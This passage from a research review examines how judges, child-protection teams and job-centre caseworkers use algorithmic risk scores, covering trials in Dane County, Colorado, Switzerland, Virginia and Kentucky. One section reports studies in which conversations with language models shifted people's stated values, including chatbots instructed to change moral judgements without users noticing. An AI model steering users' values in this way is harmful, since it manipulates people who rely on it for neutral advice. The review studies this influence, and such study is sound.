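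### Judges and the defendant's social class

Professional judges may respond differently from online workers. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk information. The poorer man was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and the richer one was a computer technician with a degree.

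Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probabilities of a jail or prison sentence:

| Defendant | No risk information | Risk information included |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same risk information raised the chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points for the poorer defendant and lowered it by about 15 for the richer one. The average of the two barely changed, from 52.7% without the information to 52.8% with it. A court that checked only its overall incarceration rate would have concluded that the information made no difference.

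Skeem and her colleagues suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. Without risk information, judges may have thought mainly about blame, and the poorer man benefited. The risk information may have turned their attention to future crime, where his poverty counted against him. This would be a change in how much weight judges gave to each concern, which a designer would have trouble predicting from the accuracy of the score.

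They also mention a second possibility, that stereotypes led judges to see the same score as a sign of greater danger when the man was poorer, which would be a change in their estimates of risk. The judges didn't give those estimates separately, so the study can't distinguish between the two possibilities, as Green and Chen tried to do.

If the judges were split evenly, about 85 read each version, and the total swing of about 30 points is nearly three standard errors. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the swing is uncertain. The researchers had tentatively expected the risk information to have the same effect for both defendants, so the reversal needs to be replicated. They also chose a medium-risk case that could reasonably end in either probation or incarceration, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where judges know more about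 the case and meet the people involved.

All these experiments randomly assigned who saw the score, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the score rather than to a new bail law or a change in the kinds of defendants who reach court. But the experiments also left out much of what shapes a professional's conduct. No defendant went to jail and nobody lost a loan. The Mechanical Turk participants, who took about 19 minutes on average, had no caseload, no colleagues to consult and no reason to fear for their careers if a released defendant committed a crime. Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople. This makes a similar effect in real offices plausible, though professionals may also resist a score that they see as a threat to their judgement. Only records from working courts can show how judges use real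 scores over several years.

### Conversations with language models

A language model's advice usually contains no probability, so researchers can't hold believed risk constant as Green and Chen did, but they can measure people's values directly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Each participant dealt with three and filled in a questionnaire about values after each one. For the second dilemma, some talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help with reasoning without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The control group read a fixed list of considerations written by the same models and couldn't reply.

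The questionnaire measures how important personal interests, such as achievement and independence, are to people relative to social ones, such as caring for others and respecting tradition. After the conversations, participants put more weight on personal interests than the control group did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. This difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without a model.

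All three models had similar effects, but this is weaker confirmation than three independent comparisons would give, because they shared a control group. Anything unusual about that group would have affected every result. The control group also read AI-written text, and nobody discussed the dilemma with another person, so we can't tell whether the shift came from something particular to language models or from talking a dilemma through with anyone.

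It is also unclear whether the shift led anyone to recommend a different choice. Participants reused words and ideas from their conversations, but their advice did not become detectably more alike. Green and Chen's participants, by contrast, changed their decisions but not their stated priorities. A designer who relies only on a questionnaire, or only on decisions, could miss a change.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used chatbots instructed to shift people's moral judgements. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, five-minute chats changed participants' judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so people's impressions of a chatbot may be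 a poor guide to whether it is influencing them. But a person can change their judgement on a moral question after learning a fact or accepting an argument, without changing the weight they give to different values.

A model could influence people's priorities without such instructions if its ordinary advice favours some values over others. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from forced choices in everyday dilemmas. The models gave more weight to exploration and growth in career advice, and to security and stability in advice focused on women. The study didn't measure how these choices affect people, so it can't show that such preferences caused the shift Rahman and colleagues found.

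Even if the shift fades by the next task, a caseworker who consults a model about every case would be exposed to the same influence again just before each decision. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of regular use, so we don't know whether the effect would build up, stay the same or wear off as the output became familiar.

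## Randomised field trials in courts, child protection and job centres

In a randomised field trial, officials make real decisions, and chance determines which officials see a model's output or which cases they see it for. As in the experiments with online workers and judges, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck comes from access to the output. Access may have a smaller effect than use, because some officials never look at the output. The trial also doesn't record what an official believed about a case or how they weighed the two kinds of error. Green and Chen tried to separate these beliefs and weightings in the laboratory.

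### A pretrial score in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to set cash bail or accept a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial there of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with other considerations, including the county's tolerance for risk, and recommends bail or a bond using the designer's cutoff. The purpose was to help the judge prevent crimes and missed court dates without being unnecessarily harsh.

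Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record. The trial enrolled cases for 30 months, and the analysis covers 1,891 people from the first 12 months.

The printout had almost no effect on how often the judge set bail. The judge set it in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it, and the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. New crimes followed in 28.0% of cases without the printout and 27.3% with it, missed court dates in 29.3% and 29.7%, and new violent crimes in 5.2% and 6.3%. All of these differences could easily be due to chance.

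The individual decisions did change, however. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the formula's recommendations, which exist for every case whether or not the judge saw them.

| What the formula recommended | Judge set bail, no printout | Judge set bail, printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
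| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge agreed with the formula in 5.6 more cases per 100 when given the printout, with a standard error of 2.0. Bail became more common where the formula recommended it and less common elsewhere, so the overall bail rate barely changed. Green and Chen's participants showed the same pattern in their pretrial experiment. In the judge's case, better information, a greater weight on risk or fear of blame could explain it. Even with the printout, the judge departed from the formula in almost a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient, and so kept most of the real authority.

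It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can see how a person who got bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around part of this problem. Let *r* be the share of people who would commit a new crime if they got a signature bond, which should be the same in both groups. Say the judge sets bail in a share *b* of cases, and in a share *x* accepts a bond from someone who then commits a crime. The judge must have set bail for *r* − *x* of the people who would have offended, so the share who got bail needlessly is

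*b* − (*r* − *x*) = *b* + *x* − *r*.

We don't know *r*, but it cancels out when we subtract one group's result from the other's. In Imai and colleagues' counts, *x* fell from 22.4% to 21.3% with the printout while *b* rose by 0.4 points, so needless bail fell by about 0.7 points. The two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points by a simple calculation, so this is no evidence of improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for each person's characteristics and also found no significant change in the judge's errors.

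The formula never decided a case by itself in the trial, but we can partly compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions. When the formula recommended bail and the judge accepted a bond instead, the person's later behaviour shows whether bail would have been needless. When the judge set bail against the formula's recommendation, we don't know how the person would have behaved without bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible results. Across that range, the formula alone would have set bail needlessly more often than the judge did.

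Whether that makes the formula worse depends on how someone weighs the errors. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better if one needless bail is considered at least as bad as 1.63 missed cases, a cutoff of 62% or higher. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better at cutoffs of about 26% or higher. At lower cutoffs, the data don't show which was better. The team tried weights from 1:100 to 100:1 and found none at which the formula was clearly better. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, which would also have set bail needlessly more often than the judge.

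These results are provisional because both analyses use interim data covering about 40% of the enrolled cases. The share of people recorded as missing a court date is 29% in the first analysis and 18% in the second, which used slightly updated data, so the results for decisions are more reliable than those for outcomes. Imai and colleagues also found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with higher-risk men. The share of women who got signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, but with only 400 women in the sample, the rise could be due to chance.

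The judge also handled both groups of cases, those with a printout and those without. A judge who reads hundreds of printouts may learn what the formula treats as risky and apply that to the cases without one, which would make the printout's effect look smaller than it is. Imai and colleagues assume that one case did not affect another and report evidence for this. The small average effect is in line with other research. The 2026 text of *Man and machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

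### A risk score for child-protection teams

Child-protection agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss new reports and must all agree on what to do. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a risk score helped these teams choose which reports to investigate. About 170 workers took part, whereas the Dane County trial evaluated a single judge.

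The Centre for Social Data Analytics built the model to predict whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. It scores each child from 1 to 20, where 1 means a chance below 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. The model relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and doesn't use the new allegation.

The designers wanted the score to help workers find the children who most needed a visit, but they didn't want workers to rank children by score alone. State law sometimes rules that out. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and they shouldn't investigate a report about a child with a long history if it doesn't describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it. Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score but let them make every decision.

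From November 2020 to March 2022, a random draw determined whether the teams could see scores for a household. Each child stayed in the same group if someone reported the family again, so the trial compares continued access with no access. The sample has 4,681 children. The teams' notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which depend less on the agency's own decisions than foster care placements do. They combined six kinds of hospital visit into an equally weighted index. The *p*-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

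| Harm after the report | Without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
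| Visits for assault or self-harm per child | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Visits with confirmed maltreatment per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

All the estimates point towards less harm, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the combined index runs from a reduction of about 0.10 standard deviations to almost no effect. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and a simple count of visits gives a *p*-value of 0.10. The 60% drop in severe cases amounts to about 20 children, and the original plan did not include that analysis. The trial found no clear change in foster care placements or in new reports about the same children, although it was too small to detect even large changes in placements.

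The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many children as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. An agency that measured success by how often its workers investigated high-scoring children would have concluded that the score was useless.

But the teams did choose different children. The two groups of households started out alike, so Grimon and Mills could compare later harm among the children whom nobody investigated. It was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had seen the scores, which suggests that they had become better at recognising who was safe. The difference was largest among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, whose average harm index was almost 0.6 without the score and 0.1 with it. Neither result quite reaches the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Investigators, who generally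 didn't know the scores, also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had seen the scores, compared with 6% when the teams had not.

The meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could spend more time on what had changed. The reductions in harm were mostly in complicated cases, such as those where uncertainty was recorded in the notes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the groups of words themselves and can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to think about history.

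Workers may also have departed from the score because it predicts which children are at risk, whereas they must decide which children another visit would help. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. We can't infer the teams' effective values from how closely their choices track the score, because a team with exactly the agency's aims could have good reasons to depart from it.

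Access to the score also seems to have changed how the teams treated Black children. Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores when the teams could not see the score, but about as likely when they could. However, the county is mostly white, and the sample has only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. An earlier version of the paper reported strong evidence that the score narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children. That finding came from a software error, according to the February 2026 version, and the reductions are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

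Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, they estimated slightly less harm when workers decided with the help of the score, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The clearer difference was that the model alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did, without evidence of a greater benefit to those families.

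A similar trial at another agency was less informative. Grimon and Mills report that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial randomised again each time someone reported a family, so many children moved between groups. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and it could not show whether children were better off.

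### Swiss forecasts that changed nothing

The Swiss government tried a similar approach much earlier, with a very different result. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a 2005 pilot in 21 employment offices. Its sponsor, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, wanted caseworkers to send jobseekers to the programmes that would do most to get them into work. The model predicted how many months of stable employment each person would have in the year after starting each type of programme.

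For one jobseeker, the software predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 after computer training and 2.7 after a course in job searching. The difference between the first two was too small to be reliable, so the software marked both as the best options. It advised the caseworker to choose one of them, though the caseworker could choose anything.

The researchers randomised caseworkers instead of jobseekers, because a caseworker who saw forecasts for half of their clients might apply what they learned to the rest. About half of the regular caseworkers in each office got access to the forecasts (146 caseworkers), and 137 did not. The researchers calculated forecasts for both groups' clients, so they could check how often caseworkers without access chose the recommended programme anyway. They excluded Geneva, where caseworkers almost completely ignored the system and the random assignment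 seems to have broken down. That left about 31,500 jobseekers.

Caseworkers chose the top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers and one of the best options for 29%, whether or not they had access to the recommendations. Allowing more time for a caseworker to act on the advice did not change the overall conclusion.

Part of the reason is that caseworkers looked at the forecasts for only 37% of the jobseekers in the treatment group, and 15% of caseworkers never looked at any. But that can't be the whole explanation. If looking had persuaded caseworkers to follow the top recommendation for an extra 10 of every 100 jobseekers whose forecasts they saw, the overall rate would have risen by 3.7 points, from 12% to almost 16%. To adjust for how few forecasts were seen, Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the effect of looking, which avoids comparing keen caseworkers with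 reluctant ones. The estimates were mostly close to zero, and the only statistically significant one in the short term, for new jobseekers in Basel, was negative.

The Colorado teams also didn't follow their score closely, yet harm to children appears to have fallen. The Swiss caseworkers might also have used their forecasts indirectly, but the researchers found no clear effect on employment either.

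### Why officials might leave an output unused

Behncke and colleagues note that Swiss law strongly favours rapid employment and gives no weight to personal wellbeing. Most of the Swiss caseworkers had other priorities. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, around 40% said their main goal was to improve the client's personal situation, 35% said lasting employment and 25% said rapid employment. A caseworker who mainly wants to help a client recover from the shock of losing a job has little reason to open a forecast of how many months the client will spend in work.

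A caseworker who fully shares the law's aims might also leave the tool closed. She may trust her own experience more, choose courses out of habit, or have too little time to log in before the next appointment. In each case, caseworkers' choices would match the recommendations equally often in both groups, so we can't tell from the null effect which explanation is right.

Behncke and colleagues ruled out the explanation that caseworkers were already making the recommended choices, because the control group's choices were clearly different. They suggest that caseworkers may have been overconfident or feared that a successful pilot would lead to a system they had to obey. In Canada, similar fears among staff helped stop a comparable system before anyone used it. Such resistance is a dispute over who should decide, and it can arise even when both sides want the same thing for the jobseeker.

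An official can also believe a score and still make the same decision, because the score leaves their estimate on the same side of the cutoff. If most cases are like this, a trial will find little effect even when the official and the designer agree completely.

The way an office introduces the output may also matter. In Colorado, someone in the meeting, usually the supervisor, routinely looked up the score after reading out the allegation. Swiss caseworkers were given an hour's introduction and then had to log in to a separate website. This may help explain why the Colorado teams used their score more, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

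Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers a bonus for following the forecasts during a pilot. This would show whether following the forecasts can get more people into work, but not why caseworkers had ignored them, since a large enough bonus could persuade those who disagreed with the aim as well as those who were just busy. A trial designed to find the reason could give one group of caseworkers longer appointments, a second group a record of how accurate past forecasts had been, and a third group a forecast of their clients' wellbeing. If only the third group started to use the system, the most likely obstacle would be a disagreement over aims.

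## Before-and-after studies of risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky courts

When a state introduces a risk score in all its courts at once, access to the score isn't randomised, so researchers have to compare decisions before and after the change and consider what else could explain any difference. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, but there is much more of it. The Dane County results cover one judge over 12 months, while the Virginia and Kentucky records cover many judges over several years, long enough to show whether judges kept using a score after it stopped being new.

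### Virginia's sentencing score

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and asked a new sentencing commission to choose them with a risk score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations, and that neither incarceration nor crime fell detectably. Their working paper of the same title (2019) describes the score in detail.

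The commission analysed 1,500 nonviolent offenders and assigned points to facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years of release. These included the type of offence, criminal record, sex, age, employment and marital status. Anyone under 30 got 13 points for their age, and anyone with five or more earlier adult incarcerations got nine for those. On these two items alone, a 25-year-old who had never been in jail scored as a higher risk than a 50-year-old who had been there five times.

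The commission set the cutoff to pick out the 25% of defendants with the lowest scores. From July 2002, courts across the state used the score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the ordinary guidelines recommended jail or prison. If they scored below the cutoff, the cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This meant probation or another sentence without custody for people facing jail, and probation or a shorter jail term for people facing more than a year in prison. The paperwork gave no probability of reoffending, so judges had no percentage to compare with a cutoff of their own.

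Judges were free to ignore a tick recommending diversion. They had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the usual sentence still counted as within them, so a judge could jail someone whom the commission wanted to divert without explaining why. The legislature reappoints judges every eight years, and it did not formally begin to consider their compliance with the guidelines until 2009. Prosecutors also had a say, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas and the lawyers could see the score while they negotiated. Stevenson and Doleac use "judges" as shorthand, but a judge and a prosecutor often shared the decision.

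### How sentences changed

A person just above the cutoff and a person just below it have almost the same score, but only one gets the tick. The *Online Appendix* to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) reports that, in the first two years, people just above the cutoff received sentences about 1.75 months longer (standard error 0.8 months) than people just below it. The average sentence was 10.7 months. The working paper also found that people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

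The tick therefore mattered, but judges diverted only 44% of the people with one. They also diverted 16% of those without one, a group almost twice as large, so about two in five diversions went to people the score had not selected.

To estimate the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with those who never got this score, such as people convicted of burglary. Suppose the share going to jail or prison falls from 79% to 77% among eligible defendants and from 60% to 57% among the rest. Courts have become more lenient with both groups, but less so with the eligible one, so the score is estimated to have raised that group's share by one percentage point. A further comparison between young and old defendants shows whether the score affected the young more.

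This method assumes that the groups would have followed parallel paths without the score, as they roughly did before 2002. The comparison group helps to catch changes that could be mistaken for effects of the score. For example, the share of defendants under 23 fell by 1.6 percentage points among those eligible after the score was introduced, but it fell by about as much among everyone else.

The estimates below cover sentences from July 2000 to June 2004. The changes in incarceration by age and race come from the working paper, and the rest from the appendix.

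| Outcome | Estimated effect of the score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 points | 0.8 |
| Length of sentence | +4% | 2 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | 0.5 |
| Chance of jail or prison, under-23s compared with older defendants | +4.2 points | 1.7 |
| Length of sentence, under-23s compared with older defendants | +12% | 5 |
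| Chance of jail or prison, Black defendants compared with others | −1.4 points | 1.7 |
| Length of sentence, Black defendants compared with others | +4% | 5 |

These effects are probably smaller than the effect on people who had a score, because courts calculated one for only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible.

The tick could only recommend leniency, yet the average sentence did not fall, probably because judges treated a missing tick as a warning. The working paper estimates that sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. The Dane County judge responded to the printout in much the same way. Virginia's legislature had wanted fewer nonviolent offenders behind bars, but the number stayed about the same while the mix of people changed.

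The working paper found a statistically significant rise of 1.0 point in new convictions, even though keeping riskier people in custody for longer should still have prevented some crime. The later estimate is a rise of 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant. Counting the three years from release instead of from sentencing gives a rise of 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.6, so the result depends partly on when the three years start.

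But the change in sentences was probably too small for the study to detect any benefit. By the working paper's rough estimate, doubling a sentence cuts the chance of a new felony charge within three years by about 35 points. At that rate, giving the riskiest fifth of defendants 10% longer sentences would prevent new charges for about 3.5% of them, while giving the safest fifth 7% shorter sentences would lead to new charges for about 2.5% of them. If nobody else's sentence changed, the overall rate of new charges would fall by about 0.2 points. The standard error for that rate is 0.8 points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

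The score also predicted poorly. It ranked 58% of pairs correctly, about the same as Epic's score for missed appointments. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data, but it ranked only 59% correctly.

Racial disparities didn't clearly change statewide, but in the half of the sample whose judges responded most to the tick, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Black defendants tended to have higher scores, and judges were more likely to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. In an analysis in the appendix, Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Stevenson and Doleac treat the 17% figure as a warning rather than a forecast, because judges who respond more to a score may differ from their colleagues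 in other ways.

### Leniency towards the young

Judges used the same discretion to favour young defendants. Among defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter. The working paper found that they were also 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted, whether or not they had a tick.

Stevenson and Doleac think judges had a second objective, which was to be lenient with young defendants. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people are more impulsive and easier to influence, and so less to blame for what they do. But youth also raises a defendant's risk score, which favors custody. Since age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, a judge who won't hold youth against a defendant gives up much of the score's potential benefit.

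Under the cutoff rule, such a judge could disagree with the score without misjudging anyone's risk. Suppose she thinks that failing to jail someone who reoffends is four times as bad as needlessly jailing a 40-year-old, and that needlessly jailing a 20-year-old is twice as bad as needlessly jailing the 40-year-old. Her cutoff is 1/(1 + 4) = 20% for the older defendant and 2/(2 + 4) = 33% for the younger one. If both have a 25% risk, she jails the older defendant and diverts the younger one. An analyst who assumed a single cutoff would call one of these decisions a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors in this way.

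The apparent leniency towards young people could also come from differences in criminal records, rather than from mercy. If a 22-year-old and a 50-year-old have the same score, the younger one usually has the shorter record, because being young raises the score. A judge who ignored age and sentenced on records alone would therefore look lenient towards the young. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence removes some of this difference, because the guidelines also depend on criminal record, but it may not remove all of it.

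A judge could also share the legislature's interest in preventing crime but believe that jail turns young people into worse offenders. The working paper doesn't support that belief for defendants in general. People just above the cutoff, who were more likely to go to jail, were about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 percentage points less likely within seven. The estimates for under-23s were similar but too imprecise to be conclusive. Judges could still have acted on the belief even if it was wrong.

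The last possibility is that judges knew something about young defendants that the score missed. Stevenson and Doleac compared judges' departures from the score with the predictions of a risk model they had built themselves, and found no sign that the two matched. But that model uses much the same court records as the score, so it can't capture what a judge learns from a defendant's family or employer. In their 2024 abstract, Stevenson and Doleac call the departures only "suggestive of alternative objectives", and the evidence supports little more than that without the further methods researchers use to infer aims from decisions.

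Even with this leniency, the score left young defendants worse off relative to older ones, as the table shows. Virginia also made it easier for prosecutors and probation officers to see juvenile records when it introduced the score, which could have contributed. That change applied to every kind of case, so the comparison with ineligible defendants should cancel out its effect, unless juvenile records mattered more in drug, theft and fraud cases than in others.

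### What strict adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the score. The result depends on how "following" is defined, and they try several definitions in their appendix. These are the simulated changes in the chance of jail or prison, in percentage points, with standard errors of about 1 or 2 points.

| Rule | All eligible defendants | Under-23s compared with older defendants | Black defendants compared with others |
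|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody with a tick goes to jail or prison | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| The same, but anyone with a tick who was facing prison gets 12 months in jail | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| Nobody with a tick goes to jail or prison, and everyone else gets the average sentence for their score and guideline sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |

The first rule would have given the legislature a large reduction in incarceration, whereas actual incarceration did not fall. The rule can only shorten the sentences of defendants whom the score selects for diversion and leaves all other sentences unchanged, so no young defendant would have spent longer in custody than they actually did. Young defendants would have benefited less than older ones only because the score selects fewer of them. The third rule also removes the leniency that judges showed to young defendants whom the score did not select. How much a stricter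 law would harm young defendants therefore depends heavily on whether it would only require judges to divert the people the score selects, or would also stop them from diverting anyone else.

The third rule also reduces incarceration less than the first, probably because average sentences put some people whom a judge would have released in custody for a short time. A fourth version, which combines average sentences with 12 months in jail for low-risk people facing prison, raises incarceration by 5 points.

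The working paper reported only how strict adherence to the risk scores would change the gaps between groups. In its simulation, incarceration rose by 16 points for young defendants relative to older ones and by 4 points for Black defendants relative to white ones, so strict adherence looked mostly harmful. The 2024 article also counts the overall fall in incarceration as a benefit. This gives a fairer picture of judges' discretion, which prevented that fall but also protected young and Black defendants from the relative increases.

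### Kentucky's presumption of release

Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides?* describes the version in force from March 2011 to July 2013, which classed scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the score and created a presumption that people at low or moderate risk would be released without money bail. Judges could still override that presumption.

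Releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points within months of the law, and by more for people at low or moderate risk, as The Intercept (2020) reports from a study by Stevenson. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found a much smaller rise in the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who actually got out, from 63% to 67%. That share would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The 13-point rise may be larger than the 4-point rise partly because some people released without bail would previously have paid it and gone home.

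In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after June 2011, because the recommendation changed only for the first group. Albright also compared cases near the cutoff. Scores of 13 and 14 imply nearly the same risk, but after the reform only cases that scored 13 came with a recommendation to be lenient. If the difference in bail between the two grew after June 2011, the recommendation is the likely cause.

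Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in these marginal cases. The proposed explanation is that a judge who can point to an official recommendation expects less blame if someone she releases commits a violent crime. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this raises her cutoff, so she releases more people even though she has learned nothing new about them.

Results for a separate Virginia score for sex offenders were similar. It could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet the working paper found that after the score was introduced in 2001, people convicted of rape were about 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made it safer to be lenient. The 2024 analysis covers only the nonviolent score,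 and Stevenson lists a separate essay with Doleac on the score for sex offenders.

A judge might follow a recommendation to avoid blame or to defer to the legislature. Kentucky's recommendations came with a legal presumption, which some judges may have taken as an instruction. The bail records would look the same whichever motive a judge had.

Kentucky's judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendation, and Albright found that this widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. As with the two job centres, such a gap can arise even when every judge treats the two groups alike, if the judges who follow the recommendation most closely work in counties with fewer Black defendants.

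The working paper attributes much of the wider racial gap in early pretrial studies to this kind of regional variation. Differences between Kentucky's counties persisted. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, pretrial release depends on where people live, and nearly 60% of cases were still subject to money bail.

### Why the scores lost influence

By early 2016, more than half of Kentucky's initial rise in releases without bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The early change also faded in Virginia, where the difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. Virginia judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years but 35% to 40% by 2017.

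Judges may have paid attention at first because the score was new and training sessions reminded them of it. Or they may have tried it and decided it didn't help. Many were never keen on the score. In a survey that the working paper cites, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent score, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* also found that Virginia's judges varied widely in their use of the score and were divided in their attitudes to it.

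Judges may instead have learned what the score measured and no longer needed the tick, which is a more favourable explanation. This would explain why the difference at the cutoff shrank, but not why judges diverted fewer low-risk people. Changes to the scores could also produce some apparent drift. Virginia raised its cutoff by three points in July 2004, which added slightly riskier people to the low-risk group, though Stevenson and Doleac say this affected few defendants. Kentucky replaced its scoring formula in July 2013, so "moderate risk" may not have meant the same thing in 2016 as in 2011.

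Each of these explanations could hold even if judges' aims never changed. A judge who always preferred money bail might have followed the new law while officials were watching and then returned to her usual practice. Even a judge who agreed with the law might have returned to old habits when her docket was full.

Kentucky also released some people automatically, without bail, after arrests for low-level offences, a policy that didn't depend on persuading judges. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) estimates that this programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, but that increase could have been due to chance. The programme covered less serious cases than the presumption did, so these results don't show what the presumption would have achieved if judges had followed it.

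## Telling different information from different values in decision records

Virginia's court records didn't show why judges were lenient towards young defendants, and the same problem arises with almost any override. The decision maker may weigh outcomes differently from the designer, have information the model lacks, or make a mistake. Any of these can put a case on the other side of the cutoff, so researchers can't tell from a single decision which one was responsible. They look for patterns across many decisions, but every method they use relies on some assumption about what the decision maker knew or cared about.

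### One override rate, three explanations

In the 1,000-person example, 300 people are at 30% risk. The designer's cutoff is still 20%, so the software recommends acting on all of them. Three caseworkers each face a group like this. Each acts on 100 people and overrides the recommendation for the other 200.

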